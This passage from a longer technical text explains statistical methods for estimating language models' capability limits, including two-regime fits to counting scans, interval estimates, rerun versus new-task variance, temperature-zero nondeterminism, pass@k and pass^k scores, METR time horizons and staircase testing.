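Making five attempts per task reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but each language still has only 30 tasks. If GPT-5.5 always passed 63% of all possible tasks and always failed the rest, its scores on random sets of 30 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Its actual scores across languages had a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Real models are less consistent between attempts, so the expected variation would be somewhat smaller, but much of the apparent difference between languages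 could still be due to chance in the choice of tasks.

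## Estimating the limit from every pass and failure

Dai and Fan used every result in their counting test, whereas a tester who reports only the first failure ignores all the results above it. They tested many of the 205 models both with and without reasoning, which gave 296 measurements. Each measurement is a string of passes and failures from one scan of rising difficulty.

They rejected the first-failure score because spacing the difficulty levels more closely can make the first failure come earlier but never later, and because that failure is nearly always just a slip. They used a *two-regime fit*, which splits the record of passes and failures at the level that best separates a range where the system is mostly right from one where it is mostly wrong.

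### Finding the best cut

A short record is enough to show how the fit works. Suppose a system makes one attempt at each of twelve levels.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |

The first-failure score is 3 and the highest level passed is 10. The two-regime fit assumes that the system has one pass rate up to some level and a lower one above it, and it tries every possible cutoff. With a cutoff after level 7, the system passed 6 of the 7 lower levels and 1 of the 5 higher ones, so the estimated pass rates are 86% and 20%.

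The fit then calculates how probable the record would be with those pass rates. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives tiny numbers, so it adds their logarithms. If there are n trials, k of them up to the cut, with c₁ passes up to the cut and c₂ above it, the pass rates are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood is

c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

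For the cut after level 7, this is 6 ln(6/7) + ln(1/7) + ln(1/5) + 4 ln(4/5) = −5.37. The best cut has the highest value, meaning the closest to zero.

| Cut after level | Passes up to the cut | Passes above the cut | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 | −6.18 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 7 | −7.28 |
| 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | −6.52 |
| 7 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 5 | −5.37 |
| 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 4 | −6.75 |
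| 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 | −7.64 |
| 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 2 | −6.11 |
| 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 1 | −7.21 |
| No cut | 7 of 12 | – | −8.15 |

The fitted limit is 7. The calculation includes both the slip at level 4 and the lucky pass at level 10, but neither determines the score alone.

The table leaves out cuts after levels 1, 2 and 4 because the system passed at least half of the levels above them. Dai and Fan require a pass rate above one half up to the cut and below one half beyond it. Without this requirement, a small loss of reliability could count as a limit. If a model passed 200 levels in a row and then 190 of the next 200, a cut near level 200 would improve the fit enough to be accepted, even though the model still passed 95% of the levels above it.

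Almost any record fits slightly better with a cut than without one, because two pass rates can follow chance variation more closely than one. The best cut therefore counts as a limit only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than ln n. This threshold comes from the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts ½ ln n from the log-likelihood for each extra parameter. A cut adds two parameters, its position and a second pass rate. In the example, the gain after 12 trials is 8.15 − 5.37 = 2.78, which exceeds the threshold of ln 12 = 2.48, so there is just enough evidence for a limit. After 11 trials, the gain was 2.09, below the threshold of 2.40.

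If no cut passes this test, the score is only a lower bound. Gains in the counting records were rarely close to the threshold. The median gain was about 40, while the thresholds were between 4.6 and 6.9.

The same table also gives a range for the limit, which includes every cut that fits nearly as well as the best one. A common rule accepts any cut within 1.92 of the highest log-likelihood. Here the range is 3 to 11, so twelve trials barely narrow down the limit. The counting scans were much longer and had much clearer drops, and their median range was only four lengths wide.

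### Stopping when the estimate is settled

A scan in the counting study normally ended when both the fit yielded a limit and the upper end of the 95% interval for accuracy above the cut was under 50%.

The twelve-level record meets only the first condition. With 1 pass in 5 trials above the cut, the upper end of the interval is 62%, so the scan would continue. If the system then failed levels 13, 14 and 15, it would have 1 pass in 8, the upper end would fall to 47%, and the scan would stop with a fitted limit of 7. With no passes above the cut, four failures are enough to stop the scan.

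With this rule, the scans took 45,287 trials in total, about 5% of the number needed to run every measurement up to the ceiling of 3,000 letters. Testing the commercial models cost about $200.

The stopping rule makes the reported range for the limit slightly too narrow. In the simulations mentioned earlier, its coverage was 90% to 92%, compared with 94% for scans of a fixed length. For these figures, Dai and Fan set the width of the range by simulating 200 records from each model's fitted pass rates. The usual allowance of 1.92 isn't reliable for a limit that can only be a whole number, and it gave coverage of just 78% to 89% under the stopping rule.

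The correction probably falls short because it depends on a pass rate estimated from very few trials. The simulated model was right 12% of the time beyond its limit, so it would fail the first four trials there about 60% of the time, and the scan would then end with an estimated pass rate of 0%.

A scan can also stop because the model no longer gives readable answers, and 38 of the fitted limits are lower bounds for this reason. Dai and Fan repeated sixteen of these scans, allowing replies four times as long. Six then ended in wrong answers, while the other ten still gave only lower bounds. The bounds are also estimates, and a repeat scan can contradict them. For GLM-4.6, the original bound was "at least 53", but the repeat scan gave a limit of 45.

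### What the counting scans found

The median limit was 50 letters, and limits ranged from 2 for Llama 3.2 1B to 627 for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Newer models were only moderately better. The median was 27 for models released in 2024 and 56 for those released in 2026, although the median advertised context window grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. Some newer models did much worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7 could count only to about 157, down from about 620 for Claude Opus 4.6.

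Reasoning made little difference overall. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, after checking that the switch had worked. The median change was zero, and half of the changes were between −3 and +7 letters.

A model's counting limit can be much lower than the number of steps it can follow in other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to only about 90, but it followed a chain of 299 links from one word to the next. It also kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions without reaching a limit. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to the model's ability to refer back to each link or number because it is distinct, whereas every "a" in the counting task looks the same.

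Among 24 models, the counting limit had a correlation of 0.83 with the length of task that AI agents can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. After adjusting for general capability, the correlation was 0.74. The limit's correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was only 0.31. Dai and Fan found the METR correlation while screening 66 benchmarks. It remains significant after correcting for that search, but 24 models from five companies are a small sample.

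### How stable the fitted limit is

The fitted limit depends less on the spacing between tested lengths than the first failure does. When Dai and Fan kept only every fifth length, the fitted limit fell by 2 letters in the median measurement, half as much as the length at the first failure rose.

The repeat scans of ten models were a harder test. Each scan started at about 80% of the model's original limit. The table gives the results for five of them.

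| Model | Original limit | 95% range | Limits in five repeat scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 103 | 103–103 | 101, 102, 102, 103, 103 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 131–180 | 159, 161, 162, 162, 179 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 208–208 | 209, 210, 210, 212, 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | 315–320 | 370, 370, 370, 407, 424 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 350–373 | 348, 351, 351, 358, 370 |

The repeats are mostly close to the original, but the 95% ranges are a misleading guide to what another scan would find. For both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all five repeats fell outside the range. The range measures how precisely the drop can be located in one record, and the drop may be somewhere else in the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower limit than Gemini 3.7 Flash in the original scans but a higher median limit in the repeats.

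These repeats also couldn't detect a much earlier drop, because they started close to the original limit. Later scans of Gemini 3.7 Flash started at a fifth of its limit and gave 290, 346, 370, 386 and 394. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 89 in one scan that started from a single letter and 64 in another. Dai and Fan conclude that a single scan can differ by 20% to 30% from others of the same model, and do not interpret differences of that size between models.

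A few early failures close together can trigger the stopping rule and end the scan before the tester sees whether the model would have recovered. Repeating the whole scan is a better check than using one record to narrow the range.

### The same count in other symbols

The limit could also depend on the letter "a" and the comma. Dai and Fan tested sixteen models with eleven versions of the sequence. Eight versions used commas and changed the repeated item, for example to "b", "aa", a Greek letter or a Chinese character. The other three kept the "a" and replaced the comma with a space, a vertical bar or a section sign (§).

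They then split the variance in the limits by source, using logarithms so that a doubling counts the same at any length. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance, and differences between symbols that affected all the models in the same way accounted for 6%. The remaining 18% came from symbols that affected some models more than others and from chance variation between scans.

The 77% is high partly because the chosen models differed so widely, with median limits from 12 to 295. In a separate group of six open-weight models with medians between 27 and 75, the model accounted for only 38.5% of the variance and the symbols for 30%. The choice of symbol matters more when the models' limits are closer together.

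The way the sequence is written can also greatly change a single model's limit. Replacing the comma with a section sign lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's limit from 370 to 42 but barely changed Gemini 3.7 Flash's, which went from 351 to 349. Llama 4 Maverick had a limit of 55 with "a" and 5 with "aa". The number of tokens explained almost none of these shifts. A limit of 370 therefore applies only to one model and one way of writing the sequence, and a tester who wants to draw broader conclusions about counting needs to test several versions.

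### Fitting a smooth curve instead

A two-regime fit treats the decline as a sudden step. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% to 0%:

chance of a pass at level x = 1/(1 + e^((x − m)/s)).

Here m is the 50% level, and s sets how gradual the decline is. For the twelve-level record above, the best-fitting curve has a 50% level of 7.7 and falls from 80% at about level 4 to 20% at about level 11. Its log-likelihood is −6.01, slightly worse than the best cut's −5.37, but it has one parameter fewer, and twelve trials aren't enough to tell whether the pass rate drops abruptly or gradually.

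The choice matters more on a long ladder. Suppose a tester runs 600 levels on the earlier model, which fails 2% of tasks up to level 300 and all tasks beyond it. A simple logistic curve fitted to the average results has a 50% level of about 295, close to the true limit of 300. But this curve can account for failures on very easy tasks only by declining more gradually, so it falls from 80% to 20% over 64 levels, when the real drop takes one. Its 95% level is about 226, although the model passes 98% of tasks up to level 300.

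The two-regime fit works well for that model but has trouble with a gradual decline, such as that of the system that gets 99.9% of steps right and has its 50% level at 692 steps. The table shows the limit each method would give, based on average results with one task at every length.

| Longest task tried | True 50% level | Two-regime limit | Logistic 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 steps | 692 | about 540 | about 790 |
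| 3,000 steps | 692 | about 960 | about 830 |

Neither method is accurate here, because neither fits a curve of the right shape. But when the tester adds longer tasks, the two-regime limit nearly doubles, while the logistic estimate changes by about 5%. A gradual decline has no natural place for the cut, so the cut's position depends heavily on how much of the decline the ladder covers.

A curve with a separate parameter for slips avoids some of these problems. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used one for models that reason before they count items in long texts. Its formula combines a baseline failure rate, the same for every count, with a small added chance of failure for each item. On counts left out of the fitting, its predictions had a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. A different smooth curve, used for answers without reasoning, had a typical error of 15.2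 points. Smooth curves can work well, but the tester has to check their shape against the results for each kind of task.

### One half or a stricter standard

Dai and Fan chose one half as the standard because it treats right and wrong answers symmetrically, whereas a standard such as 90% or 95% would need its own justification. One half is also hard to reach by guessing. A model that picks at random from four neighbouring numbers, one of them correct, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths.

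The practical advantage is probably more important. Finding the point where a model is usually wrong takes far less testing than finding a 95% level. Four failures in a row are enough to show that accuracy is below one half, while showing that it is above 95% with the same kind of interval takes at least 73 passes in a row.

But many users need a model to be right much more often than half the time. In another of Dai and Fan's tests, the model had to track the state of a four-state machine. By the one-half standard, Claude Sonnet 5 had no limit within the 320 steps tested, but its accuracy was only 88%, which is too low for someone who needs 95%. Reporting the accuracy below the cut alongside the limit takes no extra work, since the fit already estimates it.

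A cut-off of one half also doesn't suit every type of answer. On yes-or-no questions, guessing alone keeps accuracy at about one half, so a cut-off of 75% would make more sense. With four options, a model that guesses is still right a quarter of the time, so the rule needs more evidence. It takes 16 trials with 4 passes to show that accuracy is below one half. Dai and Fan ran 46 scans of a four-option task in which the model had to track objects as they swapped places. In seven of the scans, the fit gave a limit without enough evidence that accuracy above it was below one half.

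The estimated limit depends on how each answer is scored as well as on the accuracy required to pass. An earlier version of the study, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, accepted approximate answers. Each level had 16 sequences with lengths within 20% of a central value, which started at 32. A model passed a level if its average error was below 5% of the central value. It would pass if all 16 answers were wrong by 4%, but could fail if 15 were exact and one was far off.

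*The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, by Dai and Fan, lists scores from this version of 2,176 for Claude Opus 4 and 768 for Claude Opus 4.6. With exact answers and the two-regime fit, both models have limits of around 600. The older version also gave a score of 0 to every model that failed at the starting level, including Llama 4 Scout, which can count to 22. The two versions allowed different reply lengths too, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference. Still, an average error of 5% at a length of 2,000 is 100 letters, which is very generous for a test of exact counting.

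### What a single cut hides

Two models with similar fitted limits can lose accuracy in quite different ways. Dai and Fan combined each model's five repeat scans and averaged the results over neighbouring lengths to show roughly how its accuracy declines with length.

| Model | Original limit | Last length with at least 80% right | First length with at most 20% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 93 | 134 |
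| GPT-5 | 101 | 98 | 107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152 | 133 | 159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 205 | 216 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 | 347 | 391 |

GPT-5 has a slightly higher limit than GPT-5.6 Sol, but its accuracy falls to 20% by 107 letters, while GPT-5.6 Sol stays above 20% until 134. GPT-5.2 drops below 80% accuracy 19 letters before its fitted limit, so someone who needs 80% accuracy can't rely on it all the way up to that limit.

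The averaging makes every decline look a little wider than it is. Even an immediate drop from 100% to 0% would appear to take 7 lengths, so GPT-5's decline over 9 lengths is almost as sharp as this method can show. Averaging alone can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's decline over 41 lengths, although part of that width may come from repeat scans that dropped at different lengths.

Accuracy can also fall and then recover. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B counted the words in lists of 3 to 15 items. At some odd lengths its accuracy fell to 5%, 25% and 0%, and it tended to answer 12 for a list of 11 words and 14 for a list of 15. A single cut would hide this pattern by grouping these lengths with others where the model did better.

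A record of passes and failures also leaves out how wrong the answers were. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 56 answers beyond its limit. Only 9 were correct, but 49 had the right last digit, and the most common mistake was to be exactly 100 too low. The two-regime fit treats these answers like random numbers, so it can find where the model starts to fail but can't show that most of the count was still right.

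## What repeated trials at each level add

A tester can locate a model's limit from a single trial at each level by fitting a curve to all the results, but one trial gives very little information about how often the model passes at that level. A model that passes its only trial at level 9 could have a 99% pass rate there or a 30% pass rate, and the tester would need more trials at that level to tell which.

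### Intervals for one level

If a model passes a share p̂ of n trials at some level, the simplest 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This formula fails badly when n is small. After five passes in five trials, for example, the interval has zero width, as if the model could never fail.

The Wilson interval solves this by using the spread expected at each possible pass rate instead of the spread at the observed one. It contains every pass rate p for which

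|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The exact binomial interval contains every success rate p for which a result at least as high as the observed one would occur at least 2.5% of the time, and so would a result at least as low. It is more cautious and usually a little wider.

| Trials | All pass, Wilson | All pass, exact binomial | 80% pass, Wilson | 80% pass, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
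| 1 | 21–100% | 2.5–100% | – | – |
| 5 | 57–100% | 48–100% | 38–96% | 28–99% |
| 20 | 84–100% | 83–100% | 58–92% | 56–94% |
| 100 | 96–100% | 96–100% | 71–87% | 71–87% |

With five trials, a tester can't distinguish a model that passes half the time from one that passes 95% of the time. Even after 100 trials, an observed pass rate of 80% has an uncertainty range 16 percentage points wide. Both calculations assume that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success, and whether that is true depends on what the tester repeats.

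### New tasks or the same task again

A tester can repeat a level by giving the model new tasks of the same size or by running the same task again. New tasks show how much the score depends on the tester's choice of tasks, while reruns show how much it depends on randomness in the model's replies.

Suppose two models each solve 10 of 20 tasks at some level. Model X always solves a fixed half of all tasks at that level and never solves the rest, while model Y has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. On 20 new tasks, both models' scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. On a rerun of the original 20 tasks, model X would solve the same 10 again, while model Y's score would still have that standard deviation.

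Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, express this as a formula. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(σ² + w/R)/N.

Here σ² is the variance of the pass rate from task to task, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. More runs reduce only the part that contains w, while more tasks reduce both parts.

They measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the site LeetCode, running each problem five times per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the interval for a model's score by only 14% for a typical model and at most 23% for any model in the main analysis.

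Zhou and colleagues found that putting all 495 results for a model into the Wilson formula makes the interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same 99 problems. The results for one problem are so similar that 495 runs give only about as much information as 125 independent ones. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to separate. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low temperature setting (0.3), and reruns would probably vary more at a higher setting.

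Some ladders have only one task at each level. The counting test has one prompt for each length, and the standard Tower of Hanoi has one puzzle for each number of disks. Unless testers change the wording or the symbols, they can repeat a level only by running the same task again.

### Why temperature zero doesn't make replies repeat

A language model writes one token at a time, and its temperature setting controls how random each choice is. Replies from models on shared servers vary even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Reruns can therefore be useful at this setting, although in principle the same prompt should always give the same reply.

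The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Occasionally the difference changes which token is most probable, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a large Qwen3 model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software kept the order of numerical additions fixed, all 1,000 replies were identical.

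Such software slows the server, which is probably one reason it isn't the default. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%. In an example from *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable reply cut the speed of a batch of 11 by more than half.

Sending requests one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem either. Servers often store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this reuse changes the arithmetic even when no other request is running.

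Even at temperature zero, results vary enough between runs to affect benchmark scores. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent setups ten times each on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. At temperature zero, an agent based on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks across runs. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained for coding, solved 31.4% at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature zero. A tester who chooses temperature zero to make results repeatable may therefore get lower scores that still vary between runs.

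### Requiring several passes

Many tests reduce the repeated trials at each level to a single verdict, such as "pass if at least three of five trials succeed". The number of successes required strongly affects the score. The table applies several rules to the earlier five-level ladder, with pass rates of 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20. Under each rule, the test ends at the first level the system fails.

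| Passes required | Pass rate that gives an even chance of clearing a level | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 50% | 3.13 |
| 1 of 2 | 29% | 3.93 |
| 1 of 5 | 13% | 4.62 |
| 2 of 5 | 31% | 4.01 |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 3.44 |
| 4 of 5 | 69% | 2.83 |
| 5 of 5 | 87% | 1.94 |

If a system must pass at least three of five trials to clear a level, its chances of clearing the five levels are 0.99999, 0.999, 0.942, 0.5 and 0.058. Adding the running products of these chances, as for the first-failure score, gives 1.000 + 0.999 + 0.941 + 0.470 + 0.027 = 3.44.

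A system with a 50% pass rate on a level has an even chance of clearing it, whether the test requires one pass in one trial or three passes in five. But the three-of-five rule makes the test much less likely to end on an easy level, raising the chance of clearing the first three levels from 75% to 94%. If the tester keeps adding trials and always requires a majority, the mean score approaches 3.5, because the system clears three levels almost every time and has an even chance of clearing the fourth.

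The rule also makes occasional failures less likely to end a run early on a long ladder. The earlier model fails 2% of tasks at every length up to 300 and all tasks beyond it. If it must pass three of five trials at each length, only 2.3% of runs end before the limit, compared with 99.8% for one trial per length. A tester who moves on as soon as a level's result is certain needs about three trials per level, or roughly 900 in total. Stopping only after three failures in a row gives better protection with about 300 trials, so a rule like three of five makes more sense on a short ladder or when the tester also wants a pass rate for each level.

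This protection can fail when the repeats are reruns of the same task. If the 2% are particular tasks that the model always fails, running one task per length five times doesn't help, and 99.8% of runs still end early. Using five different tasks at each length would help in that case.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a test has 100 difficulty levels and the tester can run 100 trials. The model's pass rate falls from 80% to 20% over ten levels, following a logistic curve. The table compares three ways to divide the trials among levels. It assumes that the tester fits a curve to all the results and knows how gradually the pass rate declines.

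| Levels tested | Trials per level | Standard error of the 50% level | If the drop were abrupt, how closely the limit is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1 | 1.9 levels | to the exact level |
| Every 5th | 5 | 1.9 levels | within 5 levels |
| Every 20th | 20 | 1.6–2.4 levels | within 20 levels |

Grouping the trials gains almost nothing here, because a fitted curve combines results from neighbouring levels anyway. If the drop is abrupt, spreading the trials out is clearly better. Repeating trials at a few levels is still useful for checking the shape of the curve or measuring the pass rate at a size that matters to a user.

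The tester also has to choose between new tasks and reruns. Under Zhou and colleagues' formula, the best number of runs per task is

R = √(w × cost of a new task / (σ² × cost of a run)).

For the programming problems studied, the best number of runs per problem is about two if a new problem costs as much as ten runs, and about five if it costs as much as 90. When a program can generate new puzzles for almost nothing, as on most difficulty ladders, one run per puzzle is best.

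*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the paper's method adds questions first, then varies the wording of the prompt once the questions run out.

Running every task only once doesn't show how much the results would change on a rerun. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) suggest running a random selection of tasks twice. In their main example, a tester wants the average result of five runs on each of 880 coding tasks but can make only 1,100 runs. The tester runs every task once and 220 of them a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the skipped runs probably wouldn't have changed the score much, which justifies a narrower interval around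 it.

Their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. But their intervals apply only to the score on those 880 tasks, not to scores on new tasks.

Testers can also stop repeating a task once its result is clear. Pilditch (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) tested such a rule on an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each. The rule cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. It stops trials less readily when a model scores near zero, because a few rare successes could then matter a great deal.

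Some test designers also use many new tasks to check the levels themselves. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes a set of simulated science problems with 178 levels. Lorup accepted a level only if, on 64 newly generated problems, a program that reasons close to ideally solved at least 75% and the best program that avoids the reasoning solved at most 25%. With 64 trials, the Wilson intervals around those two rates are 63–84% and 16–37%, so even a level that barely qualifies separates the two programs, whereas with five trials it often wouldn't.

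### At least one success, or all of them

Two common scores summarize repeated runs of the same task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a user who can check the answers and keep a good one, while pass^k suits someone who needs the model to be right every time.

Suppose a task succeeds in c of m runs. The usual estimates count the possible groups of k runs:

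pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 7 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 groups of five, and 21 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 8.3%. Raising the observed rate to the fifth power would give 16.8%, which is too high on average. Pass@5 is 100%, because only three runs failed and every group of five includes a success. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

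The gap between the two scores shows how certain the results are for individual tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run in its best setup. The table compares its scores with those of two extreme cases that have the same average.

| | pass^5 | Single run | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task either always or never succeeds | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
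| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Every task has a 34.4% chance | 0.5% | 34.4% | 87.9% |

The agent's average of 34.4% doesn't show how consistently it solved each task. In a typical group of five runs, it solved about 15% of the tasks every time, never solved 47% and had mixed results on the remaining 37%.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), coding agents had to complete long chains of engineering requests. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 18.5% of runs and solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If it had been equally likely to solve every task on each attempt, it would have solved about 56% of them at least once. Princeton researchers who track agent reliability also report a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model they tested.

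On a difficulty ladder, repeated trials can separate levels where a model is unreliable from levels it can't do at all. Epoch AI combined 2025 results from maths competitions into a ten-point difficulty scale. At a rating of 6, GPT-5 was right only 69% of the time, but it solved every problem at least once in four attempts. Google's Deep Think didn't solve either of two harder Olympiad problems in ten attempts at each. Both results are based on very few problems, with only four at a rating of 6.

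Ten failures also don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since the Wilson interval for its success rate reaches 28%. The same caution applies to *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026), which ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. A task that it solves in one run out of ten has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of staying unsolved in eight runs, so the agent would probably solve some of the 83 occasionally if given more runs. Ruling out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row.

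The 35 mixed tasks account for all the observed variation between repeats. When the unchanged agent reran the same tasks, its overall score moved by 1.17 points. A tester who only wants to know how much the score varies on these tasks can learn nearly everything from those 35, but usually can't identify them in advance.

### Unanimous runs in METR's data

METR estimates an AI's 50% time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, an AI's runs on a given task either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if each run were independent and had the success rate that the fitted curve gives for a task of that length.

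An AI with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks reliably completes some of them and reliably fails others, so the time a human needs for a task leaves out much of what decides whether a particular AI can do it. Running the same task again adds little to what the tester already knows, so Nguyen and Fithian give each run less weight when an AI has many runs on one task.

### Whether failure becomes more likely during a task

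Repeated runs can also help with the earlier question of whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. A curve of single-run success against task length can't settle it, as Ruiqi Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In Zhao's model, a task of length t and difficulty Z succeeds with probability

p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^k).

Here, s sets the time scale. The risk per minute stays constant if k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Because the observed curve mixes easy and hard tasks, very different values of k can produce exactly the same curve. For curves of the kind METR fits, the slope only sets a minimum for k.

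The probability of two successes in a row is p², or e^(−2Z × (t/s)^k). This equals the probability of one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the tester can estimate k by comparing the curve for two successes with the curve for one. The table shows this for three versions of an AI with identical single-run curves, on tasks at their 50% horizon.

| Risk during the task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Equivalent increase in length |
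|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 2 times |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times |

The differences are modest, so the method needs many tasks. Four runs separate the cases more clearly, because requiring four successes shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/k), which is 4 if the risk is constant. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that found average factors of 2.33 and 2.39 in two releases of METR's data. In this model, those factors correspond to a k of about 1.6, which means the risk rises during the task.

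That conclusion assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of difficulties is the same for short and long tasks. If runs that start together share a server fault, for example, they agree more often, which makes k look higher than it is.

To reduce this problem, Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The results pointed to a rising risk for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. But an analysis of the newer release that included all runs, and only tasks METR had timed with people, found no clear evidence of a rising risk for any of ten leading models.

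The most doubtful assumption is that the first part of a long task is as easy as a separate short task made up of the same work. If it isn't, longer tasks may be harder from the start, and a k above 1 doesn't show that the risk of failure rises along the way. METR's data don't allow a direct test because they record only whether a run completed the whole task.

### The same 24 steps in a longer task

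Zhao tested this assumption with chains of small calculations. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists, and each step multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. Each task has a 24-step version and a 48-step version that begins with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 tasks eight times at each length.

The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task continued to step 48. Of the 100 tasks, 65 had more successes in the short version, 17 had more in the long version and 18 showed no difference. Three further comparisons with new tasks gave gaps of 14, 13 and 10 points. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the gap in the first 48 steps of a 96-step task was 31 points. Some of its runs gave no readable answer, but counting them all as correct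 still leaves a gap of about 23 points.

Longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main reason for the gap. When Qwen3-8B got the longer lists but had to calculate only the first 24 values, its accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with the shorter lists. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained only about half of the gap. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a separate task with the correct starting number, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task.

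These results come from two fairly small models on one artificial task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to software agents. But the effect is a good reason to distrust predictions that multiply a fixed success rate per step, such as the earlier Tower of Hanoi calculation. A model that reliably completes 24 steps may do worse on those same steps at level 48. Testers can check for this on other ladders by starting each long task with the same steps as a shorter one and recording whether the model is still correct at the end of those steps.

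## Choosing each next level from the answers so far

A test that climbs from level 1 spends most of its trials on tasks that are too easy for the system. Under the discontinue rules of intelligence tests, the answers determine only when to stop, but in an *adaptive test* they also determine what to try next. The simplest kind is the *staircase*, in which the tester moves up a level after a success and down a level after a failure, continuing past the first failure.

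### Where a staircase settles

If the system passes the current level with probability p, the staircase moves up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p. It tends to climb when the level is easy (p above 50%) and fall when the level is hard (p below 50%). Most trials therefore end up near the 50% threshold, even though the tester didn't know where it was beforehand.

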